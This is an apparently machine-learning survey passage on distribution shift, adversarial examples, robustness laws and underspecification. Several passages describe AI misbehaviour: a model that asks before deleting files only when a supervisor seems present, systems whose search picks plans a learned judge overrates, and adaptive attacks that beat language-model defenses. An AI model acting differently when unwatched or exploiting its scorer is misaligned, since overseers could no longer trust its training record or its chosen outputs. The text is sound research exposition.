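This bound is useless in the red-pixel example. The rules x and x XOR y agree on every training image but disagree on every yellow-pixel image, so D is 1 and the bound allows any error, even for a model that ignores the pixel. The sparsity theorem does better for such a model because it depends only on the features that the model and the true rule use.

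A small discrepancy doesn't guarantee low error on the new inputs either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, describe training inputs and new inputs that alternate along a line. Suppose the training inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all labeled 0, and the new inputs are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, all labeled 1. If the candidates are rules with a single threshold, D is only about 0.02, but a rule that fits the training data is wrong on nearly all the new inputs. The bound still holds because λ is close to 1, but nobody can tell that λ is large without labels for the new inputs.

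The same paper proves that no algorithm avoids this problem, even if D is tiny and the labeling rule is the same for both distributions. Every algorithm has some labeling on which, with probability at least one half, it errs at least half the time. The proof uses two labelings that agree on the training inputs and are opposite on the new ones, as in the XOR example. The situation is no better when λ is small but D is large. This does not conflict with the sparsity theorem, because position is the only feature here and the new positions never occur in training. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

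One common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and the new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The learner must choose a threshold and answer 1 below it and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, so the model answers 0 on all the new inputs. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, so the model answers 1 on all of them. If the new inputs have label 1, reweighting corrects every answer. If they have label 0, it makes every answer wrong, even though the learner has the same data in both cases.

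Another remedy is to train a network so that its internal representations of the two kinds of input are similar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this can lower D while raising λ. For example, discarding the pixel's color removes the discrepancy, but it also removes information the network needs if the right answer depends on the color.

The sparsity theorem has a similar limitation. When no sparse rule fits perfectly, its guarantee for matching features becomes the lowest achievable training error plus λ plus ε. To use this version, an engineer has to assume that some sparse rule works well on both distributions.

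### Who picks the features

Sparsity excludes the grue rule only when the listed features are the ordinary ones. Aaronson and colleagues describe each stone by the time t and by e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only e, while the grue rule uses both features. If the list instead contained t and a feature g that equals e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards, the grue rule would use only g, and the ordinary rule would need both features. This is Goodman's reply again, and allowing weighted sums doesn't answer it, because g is not a weighted sum of t and e.

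Aaronson and colleagues assume that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. That is reasonable for a table whose columns a person chose for the problem, but it helps little with raw pixels. No single pixel records whether a picture shows a cat, so a cat classifier might use 500 of the 784 pixels in a small picture. Adding the top-left pixel would raise k from 500 to 501 and k·ln n by only about 0.2 percent, which is a very weak reason to leave it out. The theorem gives a strong reason to ignore the pixel only if "cat" is already one feature, or a few, and in a neural network such features come from training.

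### Whether trained networks are sparse

The theorem covers rules that use few features but doesn't guarantee that training finds one. When a feature is constant in training, small networks tend to ignore it, because they come close to minimum-degree solutions. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 11 yes-or-no inputs, one of which was held fixed. The first three inputs pointed to a position, and the answer was the majority vote of the inputs starting there. When the fixed input was allowed to vary, the error of ordinary multilayer networks and transformers almost exactly matched that of a model that ignores it.

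Such a network would handle the yellow pixel correctly, but only because the pixel is irrelevant. If the fixed input matters, the error depends on its influence, the probability that flipping it changes the right answer. With an influence of one half, a network that ignores the input is wrong in half the cases where that input takes its new value. An MLP-Mixer, a different architecture, did not ignore the fixed input and had an even higher error.

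Features that vary together in training are a harder case. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 to each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 to each photograph of a truck. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. These networks were sparse, but they would not have suited anyone who wanted to classify vehicles.

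Which feature a network relies on can depend on the training method. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on images of handwritten digits, adding a bright pixel whose location revealed the digit. They then tested the networks on images whose pixel indicated a different digit. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the classic method, mostly followed the handwriting, while those trained with Muon, a newer and faster method, mostly followed the pixel. In a separate experiment, they varied the pixel's brightness in training and tested the networks on digits without the pixel. The SGD networks were more accurate than the Muon networks when the training pixel had been dim, and less accurate when it had been bright.

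Another of their experiments is relevant to the weighted-sum version of the theorem. A network without nonlinear units had to translate four symbols from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, its shared layer used about 4 of its 64 dimensions, and the network translated correctly for the 35 pairings left out of training. With a simplified version of Muon, the layer used many more dimensions and the network failed on those 35 pairings, although it fitted the training data just as well.

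The number of features a network uses also varies with the data. In tests on images of textures, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks learned from either a few coarse features or many fine ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) found that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model uses the same features as a smaller model, or as one trained by another method.

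### How to check

Swapping features, as in the experiments with digits, is the most direct way to find out which ones a model uses. If an engineer recolors the top-left pixel in 1,000 random images and none of the model's answers change, then with 95 percent confidence, recoloring it would change the answer for fewer than about 0.3 percent of such images. The test covers only the features that someone thought to change, and only images like the ones tested. For example, it could miss that a model uses the pixel's color only in photographs taken at night.

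The engineer then compares the distributions of those features, and of any others that should affect the answer, in the training data and the new inputs. The engineer has to identify the other features from knowledge of the subject, since no experiment on the model can reveal them. Six yes-or-no features across the two groups give 64 combinations to count. The theorem doesn't cover a combination that is common among new inputs but missing from training.

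Some algorithms perform a related check automatically. In the framework of *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), a learner receives labeled training examples and unlabeled new inputs, then either certifies a model for the new inputs or refuses to. It must usually certify one if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the method to certain neural networks without assuming anything about how the new inputs are distributed. But the learner needs a sample of the new inputs, so it can't certify a model for future requests before a sample of them is available.

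### Features that training holds constant

For systems such as chatbots and software agents, three features hardly vary in training but change in use. The first is the date, because people use a model only after its training data were collected. The second is the stakes, because in practice tasks a deleted file usually belongs to nobody and a payment moves no money. The third is the presence of a supervisor. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's output, so unscored behavior never contributes to training.

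The weight ratio for such a feature is close to zero, and the effect of changing the feature depends on whether the model uses it and whether it should. A model that ignores the date when answering arithmetic questions will do as well next year as this year. But a model that ignores the stakes may delete a customer's only copy of a file as readily as a practice file. A third model might ask before deleting anything only when there are signs of a supervisor, which would be another form of the XOR rule. Its training record could be identical to that of a model that always asks, because models with different goals can behave the same way in training.

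Engineers can vary these features artificially, but only partly. They can put dates from 2035 into practice requests, but not the events and products that real requests will mention by then. They can describe a task as real, or state that nobody will check the result, while still scoring it. A model responds only to its input, so a real change in stakes or supervision affects its behavior only through clues in that input. If every practice task has an empty inbox and round account balances, those clues stay constant in training regardless of the instructions, so engineers should vary them too.

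## Inputs next to the training data: adversarial examples

A model can give the wrong answer on a new input that lies very close to a training example. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a model's answer changes when it should not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from images that neural networks classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. For every image and network they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. AlexNet, for example, labeled altered photographs of other things "ostrich". Over 64 photographs, the average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 possible shades.

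Random changes do much less harm than carefully chosen ones. One network for handwritten digits misclassified every image after carefully chosen changes with an average size of 0.058, but random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Testing the network on images with random noise would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The same altered images can fool other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Images altered to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9 percent of the time. When they enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, the share rose to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of that size. Two networks with no training examples in common can make the same mistake, so agreement between retrained models does not rule out this kind of error.

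This is consistent with the margin rule, which guarantees a label only within a distance that shrinks as the Lipschitz constant grows. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 on the Lipschitz constants of AlexNet's eight main layers. Multiplying these gives a bound of about 790,000 for the whole network, so the guaranteed distance is tiny. They point out that such a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist.

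### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that adversarial examples arise mainly because the effects of many small input changes add up. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 input coordinates by a weight of +1 or −1 and adding the results. Raising every coordinate that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other coordinate by 0.01 raises the score by 100, because each change adds 0.01. If the directions of the changes were random, most of them would cancel and the score would typically move by only 0.01·√10,000 = 1.

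To judge whether 100 is a large change in the score, suppose the coordinates of ordinary inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so changing each coordinate by 1 percent of its standard deviation moves the score by one standard deviation. The same change would move the score by a tenth of a standard deviation with 100 coordinates, and by ten standard deviations with a million.

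Common components such as ReLU make neural networks nearly linear over short distances. To test whether linearity could explain adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6 percent. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, the error rose to 99 percent. Such changes are visible, but people can still read the digits. This explanation also accounts for why different models make the same mistakes, since models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time.

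Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare, isolated pockets scattered among ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that once an image has been changed enough in a harmful direction, the model keeps misclassifying it over a wide range of larger changes. They also tested several other explanations and remedies on images of digits with each pixel changed by up to 0.25.

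| Model | Error on altered digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Network trained with random noise | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Ensemble of 12 networks | 91.1% | not given |
| Network that also models what digits look like | 97.5% | not given |
| Network that responds only near stored patterns | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Network trained on adversarial examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

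Averaging 12 networks did not help against adversarial examples, which suggests that the examples do not come from the quirks of individual networks. The network that responds only near stored patterns still made many mistakes, but its confidence in them was so low that a user could have discarded them. Such networks generalize poorly, though, and the researchers could not train deep versions that both resisted altered inputs and fitted the data well.

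Linearity cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because a deep network can represent a function that stays constant around each training example and still gives different examples different labels. Ordinary training does not require such a function, so something else must explain why it produces a fragile one.

### Errors that are rare but close

In a high-dimensional space, a model's errors can be almost impossible to find by chance but close to nearly every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this with two spheres in 500 dimensions that share a center and have radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points to classify which sphere a point lies on, and it made no errors on 20 million more. A directed search then found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance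 of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that for any model, if a fraction μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. With an error rate of 1 percent and n = 500, the distance is at most 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling it would require cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

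The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction is north. The errors are farthest from other points when they form a single cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions, even a cap with 1 percent of the area reaches down to a height of about 0.10 above the equator, so most points are close to the cap.

A simpler network shows how training on many examples can leave such errors. It computes a weighted sum of a point's squared coordinates, Σαᵢzᵢ², and classifies the point as on the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range, but the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

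Wrong coefficients can still give right answers on almost all points. Suppose half of them are 0.5 and half are 1.09. For a random point on the inner sphere, the sum is close to its average of 0.795, with a standard deviation of about 0.019. The threshold of 1 is 11 standard deviations above that average, so random testing would almost certainly never find an error. But the model misclassifies points that get at least 85 percent of their squared length from the coordinates with the larger coefficient. The nearest such point is typically about 0.38 from a random point, while two random points are usually about 1.4 apart. The million examples determined the average of the coefficients well but left many individual coefficients wrong.

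Real images do not fit this explanation as neatly. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1 percent of the images and was an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary trained network had an error rate of 0.7 percent, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. Errors could therefore be about five times as far from the data as this network's were, without a lower error rate.

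### Directions in which the data never vary

The errors on the spheres were errors on possible data points. A model can also be right about every possible data point but wrong about inputs very close to them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider data that lie on a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space. A small change can move an input off this surface in d − k directions. The turntable pictures form a curve in a 784-dimensional pixel space, so they have 783 such directions.

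In a linear model, training cannot correct the weights for these directions. Suppose x₂ is 0 in every training example and the score is x₁ + c·x₂. The gradient for c is proportional to x₂, so it is always 0 and c keeps its initial value. If c is 50 and x₁ is 1, lowering x₂ by just over 0.02 makes the score negative. Starting with c at 0 would avoid the problem here, but networks normally start with random weights.

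Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also show why making a model reliable within a small ball around each training example may not be enough. The model should be right throughout the "tube" of all inputs within some distance of the surface. Balls of radius 0.05 around the 300 turntable pictures cover the whole curve, but according to the paper's formula, they fill at most 4.5 percent of the tube of the same radius. If the pictures varied in ten independent ways and formed a flat ten-dimensional patch, balls around a grid of examples that covered the whole patch would fill at most about 3 billionths of the tube.

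Correct answers inside the balls don't guarantee correct answers in the rest of the tube, though the model may still be right there. The guarantee also depends on how the learner extends its labels. For two flat parallel surfaces, a learner that is guaranteed to be right only within the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training examples as a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, to get the same protection. For k = 10, that is 32 times as many.

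A classifier's robustness also depends on how distance is measured. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that for two spheres with a common center, the boundary most robust to changes measured by the largest coordinate difference can be very fragile to changes measured by Euclidean length. They cite tests of a digit classifier trained to resist the first kind of change. Its accuracy fell to 35 percent when changes were limited by Euclidean length and to 0 percent when they were limited by the number of changed pixels.

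### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

A third explanation is that networks use real regularities that people do not notice. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label, also +1 or −1, in 90 percent of images. The average product of feature and label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the feature is useful. If a tiny change to the pixels can always reverse the feature, an attacker can reverse it in every image where it matches the label, which lowers the average to −1. Ordinary training never includes these changes, so it rewards the network for using the feature.

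Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered each CIFAR10 photograph slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then changed its label to that class. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person, such as "cat" for a picture of a truck. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training.

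Because the researchers chose the new classes at random, the pictures' visible contents gave almost no information about the new labels. The new network must have learned mostly from the subtle alterations, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers always replaced each class with the same other class, so the visible contents consistently pointed to the wrong label. The new network still classified 43.7 percent of the ordinary photographs correctly.

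This is strong evidence that fragile patterns contribute to adversarial examples, but it does not show that every adversarial example comes from them. In a published response, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not carry such useful patterns. The errors on the two spheres are also hard to attribute to useful patterns, since the network's wrong coefficients averaged out.

In terms of the sparsity theorem, a fragile pattern is a feature that the learned model uses. It has the same distribution in training photographs and ordinary test photographs, so the model does well on both. A deliberate alteration changes that distribution without changing anything a person would list about the picture.

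### Whether a robust classifier is possible

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes and found them large enough that closeness between classes does not make fragility unavoidable. In CIFAR10, the closest training images with different labels differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, while researchers usually test classifiers on this collection with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel value.

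With two classes at least s apart, a smooth and accurate classifier is easy to write down. Let A and B be the sets of all images in the two classes, and let

g(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A)/2.

Each distance changes by at most 1 for each unit x moves, so g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On an image in A, the distance to A is 0 and the distance to B is at least s, so g is at least s/2. So g stays positive within s/2 of every image in A, and by the same reasoning it stays negative within s/2 of every image in B. For s = 0.21, this protects against changes of up to about 0.105, more than three times the usual limit.

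The formula requires knowing every image in both classes, so it shows that a good classifier exists but not how to learn one from examples. If the measured separation also holds for images outside the collection, the usual fragility comes from which function training selects, and different training or more data might lead to a better one.

### How many parameters a smooth fit takes

A network may also be too small to represent a smooth function that fits its data. Fitting n numbers usually takes about n parameters, but *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that fitting n noisy d-dimensional examples smoothly takes on the order of n·d parameters.

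The proof begins with a single function f, chosen before seeing the data, with Lipschitz constant L. Suppose the n labels are random, about half of them +1 and half −1. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, which means that functions with a small Lipschitz constant rarely stray far from their average:

probability that |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t is at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)),

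where c is a constant. Points spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition.

If the average of f is 0 or less, f has to be at least 1 above its average on every example labeled +1. If the average is positive, f has to be more than 1 below it on every example labeled −1. Either way, f has to deviate this far from its average on about half of the examples, and each deviation has a probability of roughly exp(−d/L²), ignoring constant factors. The chance that f fits all of these examples is therefore about exp(−nd/L²).

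A family of N such functions has at most N times that chance of containing one that fits. To have a realistic chance, ln N must be at least about nd/L². If a model has p parameters of limited size, small changes in them barely change the function, so the number of noticeably different functions grows exponentially with p. Up to logarithmic factors, ln N is then about p, which gives

p ≥ nd/L², or L ≥ √(nd/p).

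A standard collection of handwritten digits has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each, so n·d is about 47 million. The table shows the smallest possible Lipschitz constant for three model sizes, again leaving out constant factors. The last column uses a weaker bound that holds without isoperimetry.

| Parameters | Lower bound with isoperimetry, √(nd/p) | Lower bound for any bounded data, √(n/p) |
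|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 1 |
| 470,400 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 47,040,000 | 1 | 0.04 |

The law assumes that the labels contain noise, that the model fits the training data more closely than the noise level, and that the model's output changes gradually with its parameters. Without noise, a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly. If training stops before the model fits the data that closely, the law's conclusion does not follow.

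About n·d parameters are also enough for a smooth fit. We can build a function by storing all 60,000 images with their labels, which takes 60,000·785 = 47.1 million numbers, and placing a smooth bump of the right height at each image. The function is smooth and fits even random labels, but it would be useless as a classifier because it returns zero away from the training images. Having enough parameters for a smooth fit therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions.

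Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on real digits, but stress that the comparison is highly speculative. They guess that the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, which gives a requirement of roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, accuracy on altered digits jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at around 3 million. The estimate is closer to these results than 60,000, the figure from counting one parameter per training example, but the wide range of guessed dimensions makes a match easier to get.

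*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) gives the bound for any bounded data. With 60,000 parameters, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 1, compared with 28 under the original law. So for data that do not satisfy isoperimetry, a smooth fit may need far fewer than n·d parameters. Neither bound guarantees that a smooth fit exists with a given number of parameters.

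Wu and colleagues also prove that L must be at least on the order of n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. The intuition is that n points in a bounded d-dimensional region have neighbors about n^(−1/d) away, and fitting different noisy labels over that distance requires a steep slope. For the digits, 60,000^(1/784) is only 1.01, so the bound has no practical effect. With 10 dimensions and 10 billion examples, it equals 10. So more data can make a smooth fit harder, but only if the model keeps fitting the noise.

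Both laws concern the training examples, while a user cares about altered versions of new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses. Suppose the label noise has a variance of 0.04, and a model with L = 1 fits the training labels exactly. If an input can move by up to 0.1, the model's squared error on altered training inputs is at most 0.1² = 0.01. Its average squared error on new inputs is at least 0.04, because no model can predict the noise. This is at least 0.03 higher, so the model's error on altered training inputs understates its error on altered new inputs.

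The same model would have a gap of at least 0.04 even without alterations, so this calculation mainly measures the harm from fitting noise. More and colleagues also show that, over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, altered inputs give the same n^(1/d) bound. For functions with small errors, the bound also depends on how far an input can move. The results link the law to performance on altered new inputs, but they do not show that a larger model will perform well on them.

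### Training on the altered inputs

The most direct remedy is adversarial training, in which the engineer repeatedly looks for small changes to the inputs that raise the model's error and trains the model to answer correctly despite them. In the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, this worked far better than training with random noise, because most random changes barely affect the score and so give the model few difficult examples.

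Madry and colleagues later strengthened the method by searching for the worst permitted change in many small steps. According to the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, their digit classifier failed only when the changes were large enough to mean something to a person, such as erasing part of a 9's loop so that it looked like a 4 or 7.

The essay also describes a similar result for photographs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist changes with a Euclidean length of up to 10, then looked for changes of up to 30 that would fool them. Two typical photographs in the collection are about 130 apart. The changes they found also altered what people reported seeing when they looked at the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same length had no effect. This suggests that the classifiers had learned to rely on features closer to those people use.

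Adversarial training has not removed the problem. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR10 photographs altered by up to 0.031 per pixel value, while the best classifiers were almost perfect on unaltered ones. People scored about 90 percent on the altered photographs, because some alterations changed what the picture showed. Researchers had by then written hundreds or thousands of papers on defenses over a decade, according to an estimate in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

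Defenses for language models have had similar trouble. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for most of them. A defense that withstands a fixed list of attacks can therefore still be weak against attacks designed for it.

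### When the search is part of the system

A system can encounter such inputs without being attacked. Many AI systems generate options, score them with a learned model and choose the highest-scoring one. The learned model is a proxy for the objective the designers intended, and any option it greatly overrates will rank at or near the top.

Suppose a learned judge scores plans, and its scores for ordinary plans are accurate and normally distributed. But it overrates one plan in a million by 10 standard deviations. A test on 10,000 random plans has a 99 percent chance of including none of these overrated plans, while a system that searches 10 million random plans will find about ten. The best accurately scored plan will be a little over 5 standard deviations above average, so the system will almost certainly choose an overrated one. A search that follows the judge's gradients can find such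 errors much faster than random sampling, as it did on the two spheres.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats this as a central problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It recounts a 2018 disagreement between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected that functions learned by gradient descent would always contain strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power would not remove them. Christiano thought that classifying every altered image correctly most likely just takes a larger model and more data, and that adversarial training would then probably work. The essay tentatively favors Christiano's view, mainly because of the photographs that fooled both people and classifiers.

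One critic commented on the essay that success with images may not carry over to a learned judgment of which outcomes are good. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted changes, and a powerful system searching for plans is not limited to small changes. Adversarial training also needs correct labels for the altered inputs. Engineers assume that a slightly altered picture keeps its label, but changing one detail of a safe plan can make it dangerous. People could label the altered plans, but this would be slow, and human judgment may have similar errors. The photographs that changed what people saw are evidence of such errors, though the essay cites them as a reason for optimism.

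Greater ability does not necessarily solve the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 article by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. It argues that many alignment proposals would fail if the models they rely on remained exploitable. The evidence from games shows that a system can perform excellently on average and still have severe weaknesses, but it does not settle how a model trained to judge plans would behave.

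How much an engineer can trust a learned objective therefore depends on how hard the system searches against it. A judge good enough to choose among ten plans written by people may be unsafe to use on 10 million generated ones. To find out, the engineer can run the search at full strength in a setting where the plans have no effect, and ask people to examine the highest-scoring results. This test works only for plans that people can judge.

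## Testing for underspecification by retraining

An engineer who tests a single trained model can't tell whether its behavior on new inputs comes from the data or from random choices during training, such as the starting weights. Retraining the model with different random choices can separate the two. If the runs score equally well on held-out data but produce different outputs on other inputs, the training procedure is underspecified.

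*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a test and applied it to models for photographs, medical images, text and hospital records. One of its introductory examples is an epidemic forecast that uses no neural network.

### One growth rate, two epidemics

The SIR model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). The number of infected people changes at the rate

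dI/dt = β·(S/N)·I − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D themselves.

Two very different diseases could both spread at a rate of 0.2 a day, with infections doubling about every three and a half days. At first, each infected person infects β·D others, and the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − exp(−β·D·z).

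| Transmission β | Infectious days D | Early growth, β − 1/D | Infected at the peak | Eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% | 94% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5% | 31% |

The case counts start to differ only as people stop being susceptible. Once 1 percent of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate has fallen to 0.197 a day in the first scenario and 0.188 in the second, a difference that noise in the counts would easily hide.

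When D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to simulated early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Someone who always started from the same value would always get the same forecast, even though the data allow many others. Forecasters who advise governments narrow the range of forecasts with outside measurements, such as how long patients stay infectious.

The problem extends beyond epidemics. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) finds that equally accurate time-series models can forecast different trajectories, and that comparing forecasts one time point at a time can miss these differences.

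### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Train the model several times on the same data, changing only choices that nobody has a reason to prefer. The usual one is the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples.
2. Confirm that all the models score about equally well on held-out data.
3. Run every model on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal differences that ordinary held-out data do not show.
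4. Judge the size, unpredictability and consistency of the differences.

A stress test can compare a model's scores across subgroups, such as patients of different ages. It can also use a new kind of input, such as pictures from another camera, or change one detail that should not affect the answer and check whether the answer changes.

D'Amour and colleagues judge the size of the spread in stress-test scores by comparing it with the spread in held-out scores, or with the differences between types of model. They judge how unpredictable it is by comparing the models' ranking by held-out score with their ranking by stress-test score. If the two rankings match, the models were not equally good, and choosing the one with the best held-out score would help. If the rankings are unrelated, held-out scores can't be used to pick the model that will do best on the stress test.

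Consistent differences in score mean that some models really are better than others at this kind of input. Differences on a single test can also arise by chance. Suppose a stress test has 100 questions and every model has an independent 50 percent chance of answering each one correctly. The scores will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, though no model is better than any other. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) measured this effect by fine-tuning two sizes of the language model BERT (training them further on a narrower task) 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimated that this would fall to 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between runs.

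### Failures that every run shares

Retraining reveals a failure only if some runs avoid it. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with "structural" failures, in which the training data reward the wrong behavior. They cite a skin-lesion diagnosis model that relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged cancerous. On held-out photographs from the same clinics, a model that uses the ink does better than one that ignores it. Every training run should therefore produce a model that uses the ink and does badly on unmarked skin.

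*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that partway through training, a small language model called Pythia does worse than chance at a task that involves a repeated name. The same dip appeared in all nine further training runs, which varied the seed, the order of the data or the starting weights. The size of the dip differed between runs, and accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7 percent.

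If every training run fails because the failing behavior scores better on the data, the engineer has to change the data or accept a lower held-out score. If only some runs fail, a model with the wanted behavior can score just as well, and the engineer needs a way to select it.

### What retraining showed in 2020

D'Amour and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times on the ImageNet photographs, using a different random seed each time. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times from a single pretrained copy. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

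| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 0.759 (0.001) | 0.862 (0.001) |
| Pixelated photographs | 0.197 (0.024) | 0.555 (0.008) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 0.091 (0.008) | 0.462 (0.019) |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 0.259 (0.002) | 0.520 (0.005) |

The ResNet-50 scores were 24 times as spread out on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and held-out accuracy did not predict which runs would do well. But the average score fell by 56 percentage points, far more than the difference between any two typical runs. Most of the drop was common to all 50 models, so picking the best run would have recovered only a small part of it.

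Models with similar scores can also give different answers. On ObjectNet, the accuracies of the ResNet-50 runs had a standard deviation of only 0.002, yet two runs gave different labels to an average of 51 percent of the photographs. On ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, they differed on 25 percent.

The medical results are less dramatic but closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a model ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, then tested the resulting models on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data. Scores varied more on these pictures than on the standard test, and a statistical check suggested that the smaller number of pictures did not explain the difference. Two of the models estimated risk about equally reliably on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly on the fifth. The accuracy of a skin-condition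 classifier also varied between training runs on some skin types, though chance could account for much of that variation.

Another model predicted kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three kinds of network, and then shifted the recorded times of day in the test data. Scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions after the shift, but the changes mostly involved different patients or different moments. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did equally well on held-out records, so the model did not need that information to perform well on them.

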